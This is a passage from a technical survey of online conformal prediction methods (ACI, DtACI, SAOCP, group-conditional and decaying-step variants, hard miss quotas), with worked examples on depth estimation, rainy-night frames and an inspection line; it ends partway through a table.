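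The other method is SAOCP, by Bhatnagar and colleagues. It starts a new learner at every step, retires each one after a limited time and combines the cutoffs of those still active. This limits regret in windows of every length at once. If scores lie between 0 and D, the regret over any k of T steps is at most 15D√(k(log T + 1)). For 20 steps out of 10,000, the bound is 214D, but the largest possible loss is 18D. The bound drops below the largest possible loss only for windows of more than about 2,800 steps.

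Even a much tighter regret bound would not prevent streaks of misses. Suppose the forecast is off by 5 degrees every hour for 20 hours and the cutoff is 4.9. Every set misses by 0.1, so the loss is 0.09 per hour and the regret over the whole window is 1.8. A cutoff of 5.9 covers every time and has the same loss, so 20 consecutive misses can have the same regret as 20 successes with slightly wide intervals.

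Both papers prove coverage results for windows, but only under further assumptions. For DtACI, the scores must be sufficiently spread out and the probability of a miss must vary smoothly with the working level. For SAOCP, the coverage error in a k-step window is at best of order k^(−1/4), plus a term for changes in the distribution. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term is 47 percentage points for 20 steps and 10 points for 10,000. DtACI's long-run coverage is less certain than ACI's. Gibbs and Candès prove that it converges exactly to the target only if two of the method's parameters shrink to zero, which makes the method less responsive to recent changes. With fixed parameters, they observed a small bias.

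Experimental results are more encouraging. Bhatnagar and colleagues measured the worst 20-step window in the last 120 steps of each of 4,227 daily series from the M4 forecasting competition. With forecasts from boosted decision trees, the miss rate in that window differed from the target by an average of 46.6 percentage points for split conformal prediction, 30.8 for an early version of DtACI and 21.3 for SAOCP, or about eleven, eight and six misses in 20 forecasts. Part of the improvement reflects better overall coverage, which was 77%, 85% and 87% respectively. SAOCP also had the narrowest intervals.

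In simulations by Gibbs and Candès, the mean of the outcomes alternated between two values that were close together at first, then far apart, then close together again. DtACI quickly increased its step size when the values moved apart. AgACI was slow to do so because it gives old and recent performance similar weight. It also never reduced its step size afterwards, which led to large coverage errors in the last phase.

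Neither DtACI nor AgACI was on target more often than ACI in the 24-step windows of the energy data. The rates were 59% for DtACI, 60% for AgACI and 61% for ACI. DtACI's average shortfall was slightly smaller than ACI's, at 3.6 points compared with 4.2. Sanchela and Anand set DtACI's parameters for 500-step windows, so this did not test how well it could do over 24 steps.

### Larger corrections for larger errors

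A method could also shorten streaks by widening its sets more after a large miss than after a narrow one. One version of Rolling RC, by Feldman and colleagues, does this by adding a correction based on how far the outcome fell from the edge of the interval. This version had shorter average streaks and narrower intervals than the version without the correction. Both have the same long-run guarantee, which does not limit streaks any further.

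ECI, the method of Wu and colleagues, adds (s − q)f′(s − q) to the feedback after each step, where s is the score, q is the cutoff and f is a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The added term is positive after a miss and negative after a success. Its size grows with the gap between s and q up to a point and then shrinks, so that a single extreme outcome does not distort the following sets.

With Wu and colleagues' example sigmoid curve, this term never exceeds 0.224. The ordinary update raises the cutoff by 0.9η after a miss, so ECI's increase can be at most 25% larger. In the earlier example of errors that jump from 2 to 50, the ordinary update needs 54 misses to catch up and ECI needs at least 43. Unless the user chooses a very gradual curve, ECI may need almost as many as the ordinary update, because the added term is close to zero while the error is far above the cutoff. After a success,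 ECI can narrow its sets up to three times as fast as the ordinary update, which could cause new misses.

In Wu and colleagues' example with Google's share price, coverage over 50 days recovers faster with ECI than with the ordinary update. But with ordinary step sizes, neither of their theorems limits how many misses can occur in a row. One of them rules out consecutive misses by allowing at most one miss in ten steps. This holds only with step sizes so large that the set after a miss contains every possible outcome.

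## Depth estimation for driving: misses concentrated where they matter

Misses can also cluster on particular inputs, as Feldman and colleagues found in road images. A driving system needs to know how far away nearby objects are, but a sensor takes longer to measure a detailed depth map than a camera takes to record a colour image. A neural network can instead estimate the distance at each pixel from the colour image, and a prediction interval around each estimate shows how far off it may be.

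### Eighty per cent of the pixels

Feldman and colleagues used KITTI, a collection of road images with matching depth maps. They trained the network on the first 6,000 frames, kept training it as new frames arrived, and evaluated the intervals on frames 8,001 to 10,000. They also assumed the true distance was known at 200 random pixels per frame, which fixed the scale of the network's estimates.

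The width of each pixel's interval depends on the network's errors at that spot over the previous five frames, which an algorithm first aligns to allow for movement. A single factor λ then stretches or shrinks all the intervals in a frame. The loss is the share of pixels whose interval misses the true distance. Rolling RC, described in the previous section, raises λ when this share is above 20% and lowers it when the share is below. Over the test frames, coverage averaged 80.00% and interval width averaged 18.04 metres.

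Coverage at the centre of the image was less reliable. Feldman and colleagues defined the centre as the middle 50 by 50 pixels and counted a failure whenever the intervals covered 60% of them or fewer. This happened in more than 17% of frames, or about 340 of the 2,000. The centre makes up only 1.2% of each 448 by 448 image, so the intervals could miss all of it and still cover 98.8% of the pixels.

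Neighbouring pixels often show the same car or wall, so one misjudged distance can cause misses across most of the object. Independent misses could not explain these failures. If each pixel had a separate 20% chance of a miss, coverage of the centre would have a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points and would practically never fall to 60%.

The average also hides differences between methods. Feldman and colleagues tried four ways of setting the relative widths, and all reached 80% coverage, but intervals based on the five latest errors had better coverage at the centre than intervals of constant width.

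### A second loss for the centre

Feldman and colleagues then added a second loss, which is 1 if the centre fails and 0 otherwise, with a target of 10%. Each loss has its own parameter:

θ¹_{t+1} = θ¹_t + γ¹(share of pixels missed − 0.2)

θ²_{t+1} = θ²_t + γ²(centre failure − 0.1)

The larger parameter determines λ, so the width depends on whichever loss currently requires wider intervals. Over ten trials, the centre failure rate fell from 17% to 9.9%, and coverage of the whole image rose from 80% to about 85.6%.

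Overall coverage rose because λ applies to the whole frame, so widening the intervals at the centre also widens those at the roadside. Feldman and colleagues do not report the average width of the new intervals, but it was almost certainly more than 18 metres.

Their theorem for several losses guarantees only that each average loss stays below its target plus an error that shrinks as 1/T, provided the method outputs the full set whenever any parameter passes an upper limit. The method can meet every target exactly only if the parameters never require opposite corrections. Here they did, and the share of missed pixels averaged 14.4% instead of 20%. By the telescoping sum, θ¹ therefore fell by 112γ¹ over the 2,000 frames. If the intervals then began to miss every pixel outside the centre, θ¹ would take more than 140 frames to return to its earlier value.

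The second target also allows other failures. A frame passes if its intervals cover 61% of the central pixels, even if the uncovered 39% show a pedestrian. The user can add a loss for pedestrians, but has to think of this failure first.

### A rare group that the intervals never cover

An average over time counts every miss equally, whatever the input. Suppose a system predicts the distance to the car ahead, and 5% of its frames show rain at night. Its errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1.9 metres in ordinary frames but always exceed 2 metres on rainy nights. A cutoff of 1.8 metres covers 18/19 of the ordinary frames, or 94.7%, and none of the rainy-night ones. Total coverage is 0.95 × 18/19 = 90%. In 10,000 frames, there would be 500 misses on rainy nights and 500 at other times.

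If the frames arrive in random order, ACI with a small step size settles near this cutoff. A log of hits and misses would show no unusual streaks. Checking coverage separately for each cutoff would not reveal the concentrated misses either, because the cutoff hardly changes.

A group that makes up a share p of the inputs can have a miss rate as high as α/p, or 100% if α/p is larger than 1. With α = 0.1, a group with 20% of the inputs can have half its outcomes missed. Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* that a method can systematically fail a minority group of frequency α and still meet its overall target. Raising the overall target can fix this, but the target has to be very high. To guarantee 90% coverage in any group with 5% of the inputs, overall coverage would have to be 99.5%, since all the misses might fall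 in that group.

### Long-run coverage within groups

If the groups don't overlap, the user can run a separate copy of ACI for each one. With γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the limit of 21 excess misses then applies to rainy nights alone, so coverage in that group is at least 85.8% after 500 of its frames. But the guarantee is still only about the average over many frames from the group, and the copy could begin with 23 misses in a row. If rainy nights make up 5% of frames, these misses would be spread over about 460 frames. For a situation that arises once a month, they would be spread over almost two years.

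Overlapping groups need another method, because a frame can show both a rainy night and a motorway, but the system must issue a single interval for it. Treating every combination as its own group soon leaves too little data in each, since ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations.

*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* extends its test of coverage at each cutoff to groups of inputs. The user lists the groups in advance, and coverage must be close to the target for each band of cutoffs within each group. MVP keeps a running total of the coverage error for every group and band. When an input arrives, MVP chooses a cutoff that tends to reduce the errors of the input's groups.

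The error bound again shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n now counts the visits to a band within a group, but the constant is large and grows with the number of groups and bands. With 20 groups and 40 bands, the bound is uninformative until a band within a group has at least several hundred thousand visits. The paper attributes this growth to its proof method, not the algorithm. The bound holds only in expectation and requires that scores not concentrate at a single value.

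MVP did much better than its bound in the AMD experiment with added noise. Its coverage was close to 90% in all twenty groups of days, including those where ACI fell 10 to 20 points short. The smallest group, the days divisible by 20, had only about 264 members.

Ramalingam and colleagues extend ACI's own update to overlapping groups. Each group has a parameter, and the cutoff for an input is the sum of the parameters of its groups. Each outcome changes all of those parameters in the way that ACI changes a single cutoff. Bharti and colleagues use the same sum but replace the fixed step size with a betting scheme that adjusts itself. For scores between 0 and D, k groups and T_j visits to group j in T steps, they prove that the group's coverage differs from its target by at most

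[U + √(2T_j α(1 − α)U)]/T_j,

where U = ln(1 + (1 − α)D(T + 1)) + ½ ln(π(T + 1)) + ln k.

In the rainy-night example, with 10,000 frames, two groups and errors of at most 10 metres, U is 17.3. Coverage on rainy nights is within 11.3 points of the target. With 100,000 frames, it is within 3.1 points. Separate copies of ACI give a tighter limit on undercoverage here, 4.2 points after 10,000 frames, but they can't handle overlapping groups.

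Bharti and colleagues also simulated 50 overlapping groups over 50,000 steps. Two of the groups each appeared in only 5% of steps, and their scores fluctuated without a lasting trend. A method that controlled only overall coverage reached at most 70% coverage in some groups, although the targets were 90% or higher. With one exception, the group-wise methods stayed within three points of the target in every group. They designed the simulation to make methods that control only the overall average fail, so it does not show how common such failures are. On hospital stays and share prices, the betting method produced slightly narrower intervals than its competitors but fell one or two points short of its target.

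Correct coverage within a group does not prevent streaks of misses. In another simulation, one rare group's scores jumped a third of the way through. The method of Ramalingam and colleagues, with a step size that had worked well before the jump, still covered every group adequately but had longer runs of misses than the betting method.

### The same gap in per-step methods

Per-step validity alone does not solve the problem. If the frames in the example are exchangeable, split conformal prediction with a large held-out sample also gives a cutoff of about 1.8 metres, so it too misses on every rainy night.

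*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a per-step method that, for independent draws from one distribution, guarantees coverage in groups the user lists in advance, even if they overlap. With n held-out cases and K groups, coverage in a group of probability p is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + K/((n + 1)p). For 20 groups and 10,000 cases, coverage in a group with 5% of the inputs exceeds the target by at most four percentage points. With 1,000 cases, the upper limit is above 100%, so it no longer prevents very wide intervals. A randomised version has exactly the target coverage in every group.

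This guarantee applies to the next rainy-night frame, whereas the long-run bounds apply only to an average over many such frames. The per-frame guarantee still averages over everything that such a frame might show, and it fails if the distribution changes.

Barber and colleagues prove that a method cannot guarantee coverage in every group above a certain size without much wider intervals, unless it is given a list of the groups. If a method guarantees 90% coverage in every subset that contains at least 5% of the population, its intervals are on average essentially no shorter than those from a method that guarantees 99.5% coverage overall. With normal errors of constant variance, they are at least 71% wider than 90% intervals.

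Restricting the guarantee to groups of similar inputs helps only if the inputs are simple enough for the sample size. Each colour image in the depth experiment contains about 600,000 numbers. If similarity is measured by the distance between these numbers, the lower bound of Barber and colleagues for exchangeable data still applies to samples of up to about 300,000 images.

### Coverage for each input

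The strongest requirement is correct coverage for every exact input, which is impossible with useful sets without assumptions about the data. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a new proof of this that also shows what must be given up when outcomes are bounded.

Suppose distances range from 0 to 80 metres and the target is 80% coverage. Suppose also that one exact image has probability zero of appearing in the sample, and we change the distribution of distances for that image so that all are equally likely. A method with valid coverage for every input must then give this image a set that includes, on average, 80% of the range, or 64 metres. But the change doesn't affect the sample's distribution, so the method must give the image equally large sets under the original distribution, even if the image determined the distance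 exactly. A coin flip that gives the full range with probability 0.8 and the empty set otherwise has the same average width.

Recent work therefore looks for weaker guarantees. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes coverage within groups as perhaps the simplest of these. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) assumes that the data vary smoothly with the input and gives nearby held-out cases more weight. With n cases, d input dimensions and smoothness s, the coverage error at an input is of order (log n/n)^(s/(2s+d)). For s = 1 and 10,000 cases, the error is 10 percentage points with one dimension and 56 with ten, ignoring constants. The paper keeps overall coverage as its main guarantee, partly because it also works for high-dimensional inputs.

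*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) uses Markov's and Cantelli's inequalities to derive probabilistic lower bounds on coverage given the input, without assumptions about the distribution. By Markov's inequality, if the overall miss probability is 10%, at most 20% of inputs can have a miss probability of 50% or more. By Cantelli's inequality, if coverage has variance v across inputs, the share of inputs with coverage at least t below the average is at most v/(v + t²).

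In the rainy-night example, coverage is zero for 5% of inputs and 94.7% for the rest, so the variance v is 0.043. Markov's inequality allows up to 10% of inputs to have no coverage at all, while Cantelli's allows up to 5%, the true share. Colombo shows how to estimate the variance from a finite sample and suggests it as a measure of how uneven coverage is. A user who estimated this variance would know that coverage was poor for some frames, but not that those frames were taken on rainy nights.

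## Data that never shift: the cost of holding the average to its target

Some forecasting systems run for years on data whose distribution hardly changes. Split conformal prediction works well on such data, and if it adds each new score to its calibration sample, its coverage given the past converges to the target. A user may still prefer ACI as a precaution, since nobody knows in advance whether the data will shift, but ACI has a drawback even if they never do.

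Suppose the scores are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and α = 0.1. Coverage then equals the cutoff, so the right cutoff is always 0.9. The examples below use these scores and the version of ACI that updates the cutoff directly.

### A cutoff that follows luck

If the cutoff is exactly 0.9 today and the step size is η = 0.05, it will be 0.945 tomorrow after a miss or 0.895 after a success, and both are wrong. By the telescoping sum,

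q_{t+1} = q_1 + η(M_t − αt),

so the cutoff is a running record of how far the misses have exceeded their target. On stable data this excess is pure luck, but ACI treats it as evidence of a shift. After an unlucky week it widens its sets, although the next outcome is no harder to cover than the last.

On stable data, the cutoff keeps fluctuating around its correct value, as the working level does. The standard deviation of coverage given the past is about 4.7 percentage points at η = 0.05 and 1.5 points at η = 0.005. El Halabi and Brandt call the corresponding term in the hidden Markov bound an adaptation penalty.

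Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that if the data are independent draws, the score function and step size are fixed, and α is a rational number, then coverage given the past is 0% at infinitely many steps and 100% at infinitely many others. This happens because independent data keep producing runs of good or bad luck long enough to push the cutoff past one end of its range or the other. Even if the model keeps learning, coverage repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to both 0% and 100%.

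At η = 0.05, the three misses in a row that lead from 0.9 to a full set have a probability of about 1 in 18,000. The 180 successes that lead to an empty set, with the sets shrinking throughout, have a probability of about 10^−85. A user of this step size will see full sets from time to time but will never see an empty one. At a typical step, coverage is several points off target.

### Steps that shrink

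Gibbs and Candès described the choice of step size as a trade-off between adaptability and stability. Angelopoulos and colleagues propose shrinking the step size over time, for example as η_t = t^(−0.6), so that later misses move the cutoff much less than early ones.

The long-run guarantee survives on arbitrary data, in a weaker form. If scores lie between 0 and B and the step size never increases, then

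|M_T/T − α| ≤ (B + η_1)/(η_T T).

The updates no longer cancel as neatly, because a miss at step 10 and a miss at step 10,000 move the cutoff by different amounts. But the cutoff still can't leave its range by more than one update. As the step size shrinks, more excess misses fit into that range before ACI issues a full set, so the bound depends on the last and smallest step size. For scores between 0 and 1 and T = 10,000, step sizes of t^(−0.6) allow the number of misses to differ from αT by up to 502, compared with 21 for a constant step size of 0.05.

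In return, the cutoff converges to the right value on stable data. The theorem requires independent draws and a unique right cutoff. The step sizes must also have an infinite sum, so that the cutoff can reach the right value from any starting point, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise they add eventually fades. Step sizes proportional to t^(−a) meet both conditions if 1/2 < a ≤ 1, but at a = 1 the long-run bound no longer shrinks. If the scores also have a continuous distribution, coverage given the past converges to 1 − α. The same holds for a model that learns online, as long as its scores stabilize too.

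Convergence is slow, though. With uniform scores and step sizes of t^(−0.6), coverage given the past still has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points after 10,000 steps, only slightly better than with a constant step size of 0.005. The standard deviation falls to 0.3 points after a million steps. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) extends the approach to forecasters who issue sets only for selected cases, and gives convergence rates for a regression model with independent data.

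### Smooth coverage as a sign of overcorrection

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the two kinds of step on electricity demand in New South Wales and on 45,000 shuffled images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They held back other measurements and images to estimate the coverage of each cutoff, which a log of hits and misses cannot reveal. (As printed, their score for the images is the same for every candidate label, which would make every set full or empty. The cutoffs can be compared either way.)

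Long-run coverage quickly approached 90% with both shrinking steps and a constant step of 0.05. The two differed in coverage given the past, which stayed close to 90% with shrinking steps but kept oscillating with the constant step.

Coverage over windows of 1,000 steps was smoother with the constant step than with shrinking steps, but Angelopoulos and colleagues argue that this smoothness is a fault. Even with the right cutoff, misses sometimes come in a row by chance. The constant-step method responds to such a run with a very wide interval, which is sure to cover and brings the window's average back to 90%. With shrinking steps, coverage fluctuated no more than it did with the best fixed cutoff chosen in hindsight. Users who judge methods by how steady their rolling coverage looks will therefore tend to choose the one that overcorrects.

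### Slower recovery from later shifts

Shrinking steps make ACI slow to respond if the data change, and the later the change comes, the longer ACI undercovers. Suppose a shift requires the cutoff to rise by 0.4. With a constant step of 0.05, this takes nine misses. With steps of t^(−0.6), it takes 112 misses if the shift comes at step 10,000 and about 1,770 if it comes at step one million.

Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore let the step size increase again when the user suspects a shift. A more general version of their bound covers any sequence of positive step sizes. The permitted error grows with the number of increases, but it approaches zero over time if increases are rare enough and the step sizes do not shrink too fast.

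Their automatic version resets the step size after 10 misses or 30 successes in a row. At 90% coverage, 30 consecutive successes occur by chance about once every 230 steps, so even on stable data the step size would keep returning to a large value and the cutoff would not converge.

On more than 3,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition, the automatic version nevertheless had the most accurate cutoffs. Their squared error was 2.0 times the variance of the scores, compared with 2.4 for step sizes that only shrink and 2.9 for a constant step size. The automatic version issued infinite sets 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.7% and 1.1% for the other two, respectively. But it covered only 88.5%, compared with about 90% for the others. DtACI, the successor to ACI, had a squared error of 5.4 and issued infinite sets 3.7% of the time.

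### How much of the cost is unavoidable

Shrinking steps exchange a tighter long-run bound for steadier coverage, but a cleverer method might avoid the exchange. Gui and colleagues ask how well any method can do on stable data if it must also satisfy

|M_T/T − α| ≤ κT^(−β)

for every T and on every data sequence. The constant κ is at least 1/2, and β, between 0 and 1, determines how fast the permitted deviation shrinks. In terms of counts, the number of misses must stay within κT^(1−β) of αT. At β = 1 that is a fixed number of misses, as with constant-step ACI. At β = 0 the permitted deviation never shrinks, and a large enough κ removes the constraint altogether.

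They measure performance on stable data by the regret of Liang and colleagues, the expected sum of the gaps between each step's coverage given the past and the target. For independent draws whose scores have a continuous distribution, they prove that the smallest total any method can guarantee is of order

T^max(1/2, β).

Up to β = 1/2, the constraint does not affect the order. Beyond that point, tightening the constraint further always raises the order. They call this abrupt change a phase transition.

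Part of the total comes from learning the right cutoff. After t steps, a method can know it only to within about 1/√t, and these errors add up to order √T. No method can improve on that order, with or without a constraint, and split conformal prediction achieves it.

The rest comes from enforcing the limit, and it arises even for a forecaster who knows the distribution. Such a forecaster's number of misses still typically differs from αT by about √T. If β is below 1/2, the limit grows faster than √T, and the expected number of steps at which the forecaster must depart from its own sets stays bounded as T grows.

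If β is above 1/2, the limit is too narrow to contain the count's usual random wandering. Ignoring constants, the limit's width is w = T^(1−β). The count takes about w² steps to wander a distance of w, so it does this about T/w² times in T steps. Holding it back takes about w changed outcomes each time, for a total of about T/w = T^β. Each change replaces a set that has exactly the right coverage with one that doesn't, only to keep the count within the limit.

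The table shows these orders for T = 10,000 with κ = 1 and all other constants omitted. The last column is for ACI with steps proportional to t^(−(1−β)), which satisfies the same kind of constraint.

| β | Permitted distance from αT | Smallest total error, any method | Total error of ACI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 631 | 100 | 398 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 631 | 2,512 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

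These numbers show how the totals grow with T but don't give their size. Even for learning alone, the proofs only show that the smallest possible total after 10,000 steps is between 0.03 and 300. For split conformal prediction on continuous scores, the actual total is about 48, or about half a percentage point per step.

The result also depends on the scores having no ties. If every case were identical, a method could cover every case, but any two-sided limit with β above 0 would still force it to miss about one in ten.

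### Intervening only at the limit

ACI's total error is of order T^((1+β)/2), which exceeds the minimum for every β strictly between 0 and 1. It is larger because ACI corrects the cutoff after every outcome, even when the number of misses is far from its limit.

Gui and colleagues instead issue the ordinary split conformal set unless the next outcome could take the count past the limit. Their method issues the full set if a miss would take the count above the limit, and the empty set if a success would take it below. They call this truncation. The method still updates the cutoff after every outcome, including those at truncated steps, so truncation does not distort later sets.

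Truncation satisfies the constraint on every sequence, whatever method it starts from. On independent data with continuous scores, truncated split conformal prediction also achieves the minimum order. The proof shows that small errors in the cutoff cannot cause a cascade of interventions, because changing one hit to a miss in the original method changes at most two outcomes after truncation.

The simulations used uniform scores like those in the examples here, with 250,000 steps and 500 runs. Truncation added almost no error at β = 0.3, and at 0.5 and 0.7 the error it added grew at about the predicted rates. When Gui and colleagues gave ACI the same long-run guarantee as truncation, ACI's error grew faster at all three values of β, even though it started from the right cutoff. The simulated data never shift, so they test ACI only where its constant adjustments cannot help.

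The next table gives rough estimates for uniform scores after 10,000 steps. ACI starts at the right cutoff, and the average gap is the total error divided by the number of steps.

| Method | Distance from αT allowed on any data | Average gap on stable data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split conformal | no useful limit | 0.5 points |
| ACI, η = 0.05 | 21 | 3.8 points |
| ACI, η = 0.005 | 201 | 1.2 points |
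| ACI, η_t = t^(−0.6) | 502 | 1.5 points |
| Split conformal, truncated at 21 | 21 | 0.7 points |

At this length, shrinking steps do worse than a small constant step on both measures because their early steps are so large. Their advantage appears only in longer runs. Truncation does far better than ACI with the same limit. The comparison slightly favors truncation, because ACI, from its starting point here, actually keeps the excess between −18 and +3. Truncating at those two limits would give an average gap of about 0.9 points, still less than a quarter of ACI's.

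But the average gap counts all departures alike, and truncation concentrates its departures in useless sets. A trader might prefer intervals with coverage between 85% and 95% to accurate ones interrupted by an occasional empty set. Truncation also does not respond to shifts until the count of misses reaches its limit. If prediction errors suddenly grow while that count is well below its upper limit, split conformal prediction may miss many times in a row before the first full set. By then it has so many past scores that new ones hardly move the cutoff, so the method may alternate between full sets and misses and still meet the long-run guarantee, which also allows the earlier run of misses.

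Many users want to avoid too many misses but do not mind too few. Gui and colleagues analyse limits that differ on the two sides, and find that the looser limit determines how the minimum total grows with T. With a tight limit on excess misses and a loose one on excess successes, the minimum total stays of order √T. The count is then constrained at one boundary but can move away from it, instead of being forced back and forth between two. A one-sided limit can still require much larger sets, and *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* notes that ACI does not strictly enforce such a limit, and that smaller steps reduce one of ACI's drawbacks but allow more excess misses.

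### Data that shift occasionally or slowly

Independent observations whose distribution changes fall between perfectly stable data and arbitrary data. Liang and colleagues designed their restarting method, DriftOCP, for this case. Its guarantee also requires the scores to have continuous distributions.

DriftOCP works in rounds of 3, 9, 27 steps and so on, and takes the cutoff for each round from the scores in the previous one. After every outcome, it checks all stretches of the current round that end at that step. If the number of excess misses or successes in any stretch, divided by the square root of the stretch's length, exceeds a threshold, it treats this as a shift and restarts with short rounds.

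Gradual drift is harder than a few abrupt changes, for which the total error grows roughly as √T. Let K be the sum of the distances between each day's score distribution and the next, where the distance is the largest difference between their cumulative probabilities. Apart from logarithms, the total is then of order

√T + K^(1/3) T^(2/3).

The second term arises because every forecaster with drifting data must choose how many past scores to use. A cutoff based on the last w scores has a random error of about 1/√w and an error from drift of about wK/T. Increasing w reduces the first error but increases the second, and the two are equal when w = (T/K)^(2/3). For T = 10,000 and K = 1, this is 464 scores, with an error of about 4.6 percentage points at each step, ignoring constants. Liang and colleagues prove that no method that sets its cutoff from past scores can improve on either rate by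 more than logarithmic factors.

A second version of the method lets the model learn online. The rates are similar, but the assumptions are stronger. Replacing one of m training examples must change any prediction by at most a constant divided by m, and the distribution of outcomes for a given input must not have sudden jumps. Both versions need independent observations, which rules out errors that persist from one day to the next, like those in the electricity simulations.

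Low regret in this sense excludes the alternating predictor, but it does not guarantee useful sets. Liang and colleagues describe a comb-like set, made by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into a thousand equal slices and keeping the first 90% of each. If the outcomes have a smooth enough density, this set covers the outcome at each step with probability very nearly 90%, whatever the past, even though the forecaster never looks at the data. Liang and colleagues therefore had to limit the number of intervals in each set to prove a lower bound for models that learn online.

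Their simulations ran for 10,000 steps with a random forest and normal noise. In one setting, the standard deviation of the noise jumped from 0.5 to 2 at step 4,000 and to 3.5 at step 7,000. If we ignore the forest's own errors, the cutoff must rise by about 2.5 after the first jump. ACI needs 28 misses to raise it that far with a constant step size of 0.1, and about 400 with step sizes of t^(−0.6). In the setting without drift, the decaying step sizes did better, and large constant ones accumulated substantial error. No step size was best in every setting, but DriftOCP came close to the best version of ACI in each.

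For these experiments, Liang and colleagues used a much lower alarm threshold than their theorem requires. With this threshold, the alarm goes off after 20 misses in a row, or after about 100 steps if half of them are misses. A fall in coverage from 90% to 80% would take around 1,600 steps to detect, although a new round may correct the cutoff sooner.

DriftOCP has no long-run guarantee on arbitrary data. Truncation could provide one, since it works with any starting method, but the proof that truncation does little harm applies only to stable data. Gui and colleagues leave open how to combine a strict long-run limit with informative sets and accurate coverage under drift.

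A tighter long-run bound suits some users better than others. An insurer who pays a fixed sum for each miss may want the total number of misses held within 21 of its target, even if coverage on a given day is several points off. Someone who relies on today's set gains nothing from that limit if the data are stable, and may get a less accurate set because of it.

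## An inspection line with a repair budget: a limit on misses at every moment

ACI's long-run bound allows a certain number of misses beyond αT. Some users can't tolerate even one extra miss, because each miss uses up a resource that arrives gradually. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, by Mingrui Liu, gives the example of an inspection line. Before each inspection, a tool lists the faults the part may have, and a longer list means more equipment to prepare. The inspection then reveals the true fault. If the list omitted it, the omission needs an immediate correction.

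The budget for corrections starts at zero and grows by one just before parts 10, 20, 30 and so on. The line can save unused corrections but cannot borrow future ones. With M_t omissions after t parts, it therefore needs

M_t ≤ ⌊t/10⌋ after every part.

This is a running quota with α = 0.1.

### On target, but over budget

A tool that omits the fault on part 4 and on 99 of the next 996 parts meets its long-run target, with a miss rate of exactly 10% after 1,000 parts. But there was no budget for a correction on part 4, and later successes cannot change that. With the usual settings (γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1), ACI can exceed the quota by up to 21 misses.

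Correct coverage at each step does not keep a tool within budget either. If a tool misses each part independently with probability 0.1, it has a 61% chance of missing at least once in the first nine parts, before the first correction becomes available. Only 13% of such tools would stay within budget for 100 parts, and 4% for 1,000. Mingrui Liu proves that the share that stays within budget for T parts shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

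Some newer guarantees hold at all times simultaneously, but they limit the probability of a miss, not the number of misses. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, assume independent draws and a calibration sample that keeps growing. With a probability the user chooses, such as 90%, the miss probability given the calibration data stays at or below α for every sample size. Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction*, replace the fixed sample size with a random time, which suits a hospital giving a new drug to one patient after another. A lower miss probability makes the inspection line less likely to run out of corrections, but several misses can still occur close together by chance.

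### Full sets when the quota runs out

Any prediction method can stay within the quota if it has a guard. Before each part t, the guard checks whether one more miss would bring the total above ⌊t/10⌋. If so, it replaces the tool's list with a list of every possible fault. This works on every sequence, even if the faults change or the tool deteriorates.

The first nine lists must be full because the quota is zero until part 10, and any fault left out could be the true one. Choosing lists at random would not help, since the quota must hold however the random choices turn out. The full list must also contain every fault that can occur and be short enough to use. For a numerical outcome with no upper or lower limit, the first nine intervals would have to be infinite.

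The guard needs to know the result of each inspection before the next part arrives. If results can be up to d parts late, Mingrui Liu runs d + 1 copies of the method in rotation, each with its own quota. The copies' quotas never add up to more than the overall quota, but each copy must start with nine full lists. With a delay of nine parts, there would be ten copies, so the first 90 lists would be full.

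With the ACI settings above, a line that starts with 21 corrections in reserve would not need a guard.

A tool can satisfy the quota without issuing useful lists. One that always issues the full list satisfies it, and so does the alternating predictor, which misses exactly when a correction becomes available.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) also studies a budget that applies at every moment, requiring that an agent's accumulated cost never exceed a limit. It shows that computing even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard in general. Prediction sets can easily stay within a limit on misses, because a set containing every possible outcome never misses, but it is harder to keep the sets small.

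### Where the extra size comes from

Mingrui Liu compares each method with an ideal forecaster who knows the distribution of the data and has no quota. Let j(q) be the smallest average size that the available sets can have if they miss with probability q. The ideal forecaster's sets have average size j(α), so the price of the quota over T steps is

R_T = E[total size] − T·j(α).

This price has three parts:

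R_T = λE[G_T] + E[Σψ(p_t)] + E[Σε_t].

In the first term, G_T = αT − M_T is the unused quota, and λ is the rate at which the average set size falls as the permitted miss probability rises above α. Each unused miss adds about λ to the total set size, because the method could have issued smaller sets and still stayed within the quota.

The second term is how much varying the miss probability adds to set size. Here p_t is the probability of a miss at step t given the past, and ψ(p_t) is the height of the curve j above its tangent at α. The curve usually bends upwards, so fluctuating coverage makes the sets larger on average, as it does for ACI on stable data. The third term, ε_t, is how much larger the set at step t is than it needs to be for its own miss probability.

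In one of the paper's examples, outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and j(q) = 1 − 5q/4 + q²/4. With α = 0.1, the ideal interval has length 0.8775, an unused miss adds 1.2 units of length, and ψ(p) = (p − 0.1)²/4. A full set is only 0.1225 longer than the ideal interval, so the nine compulsory full sets add about 1.1 in total. In many applications full sets would add far more, because a useful 90% interval covers much less than 88% of the range.

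### Three prices for the same quota

The least a method must give up to keep the quota after every step depends on when it is measured. All three results below concern such methods, and their minimum orders hold even if the forecaster knows the distribution.

| When the extra size is measured | Smallest possible order | Method that achieves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At a fixed time T, known in advance | log T | Counting |
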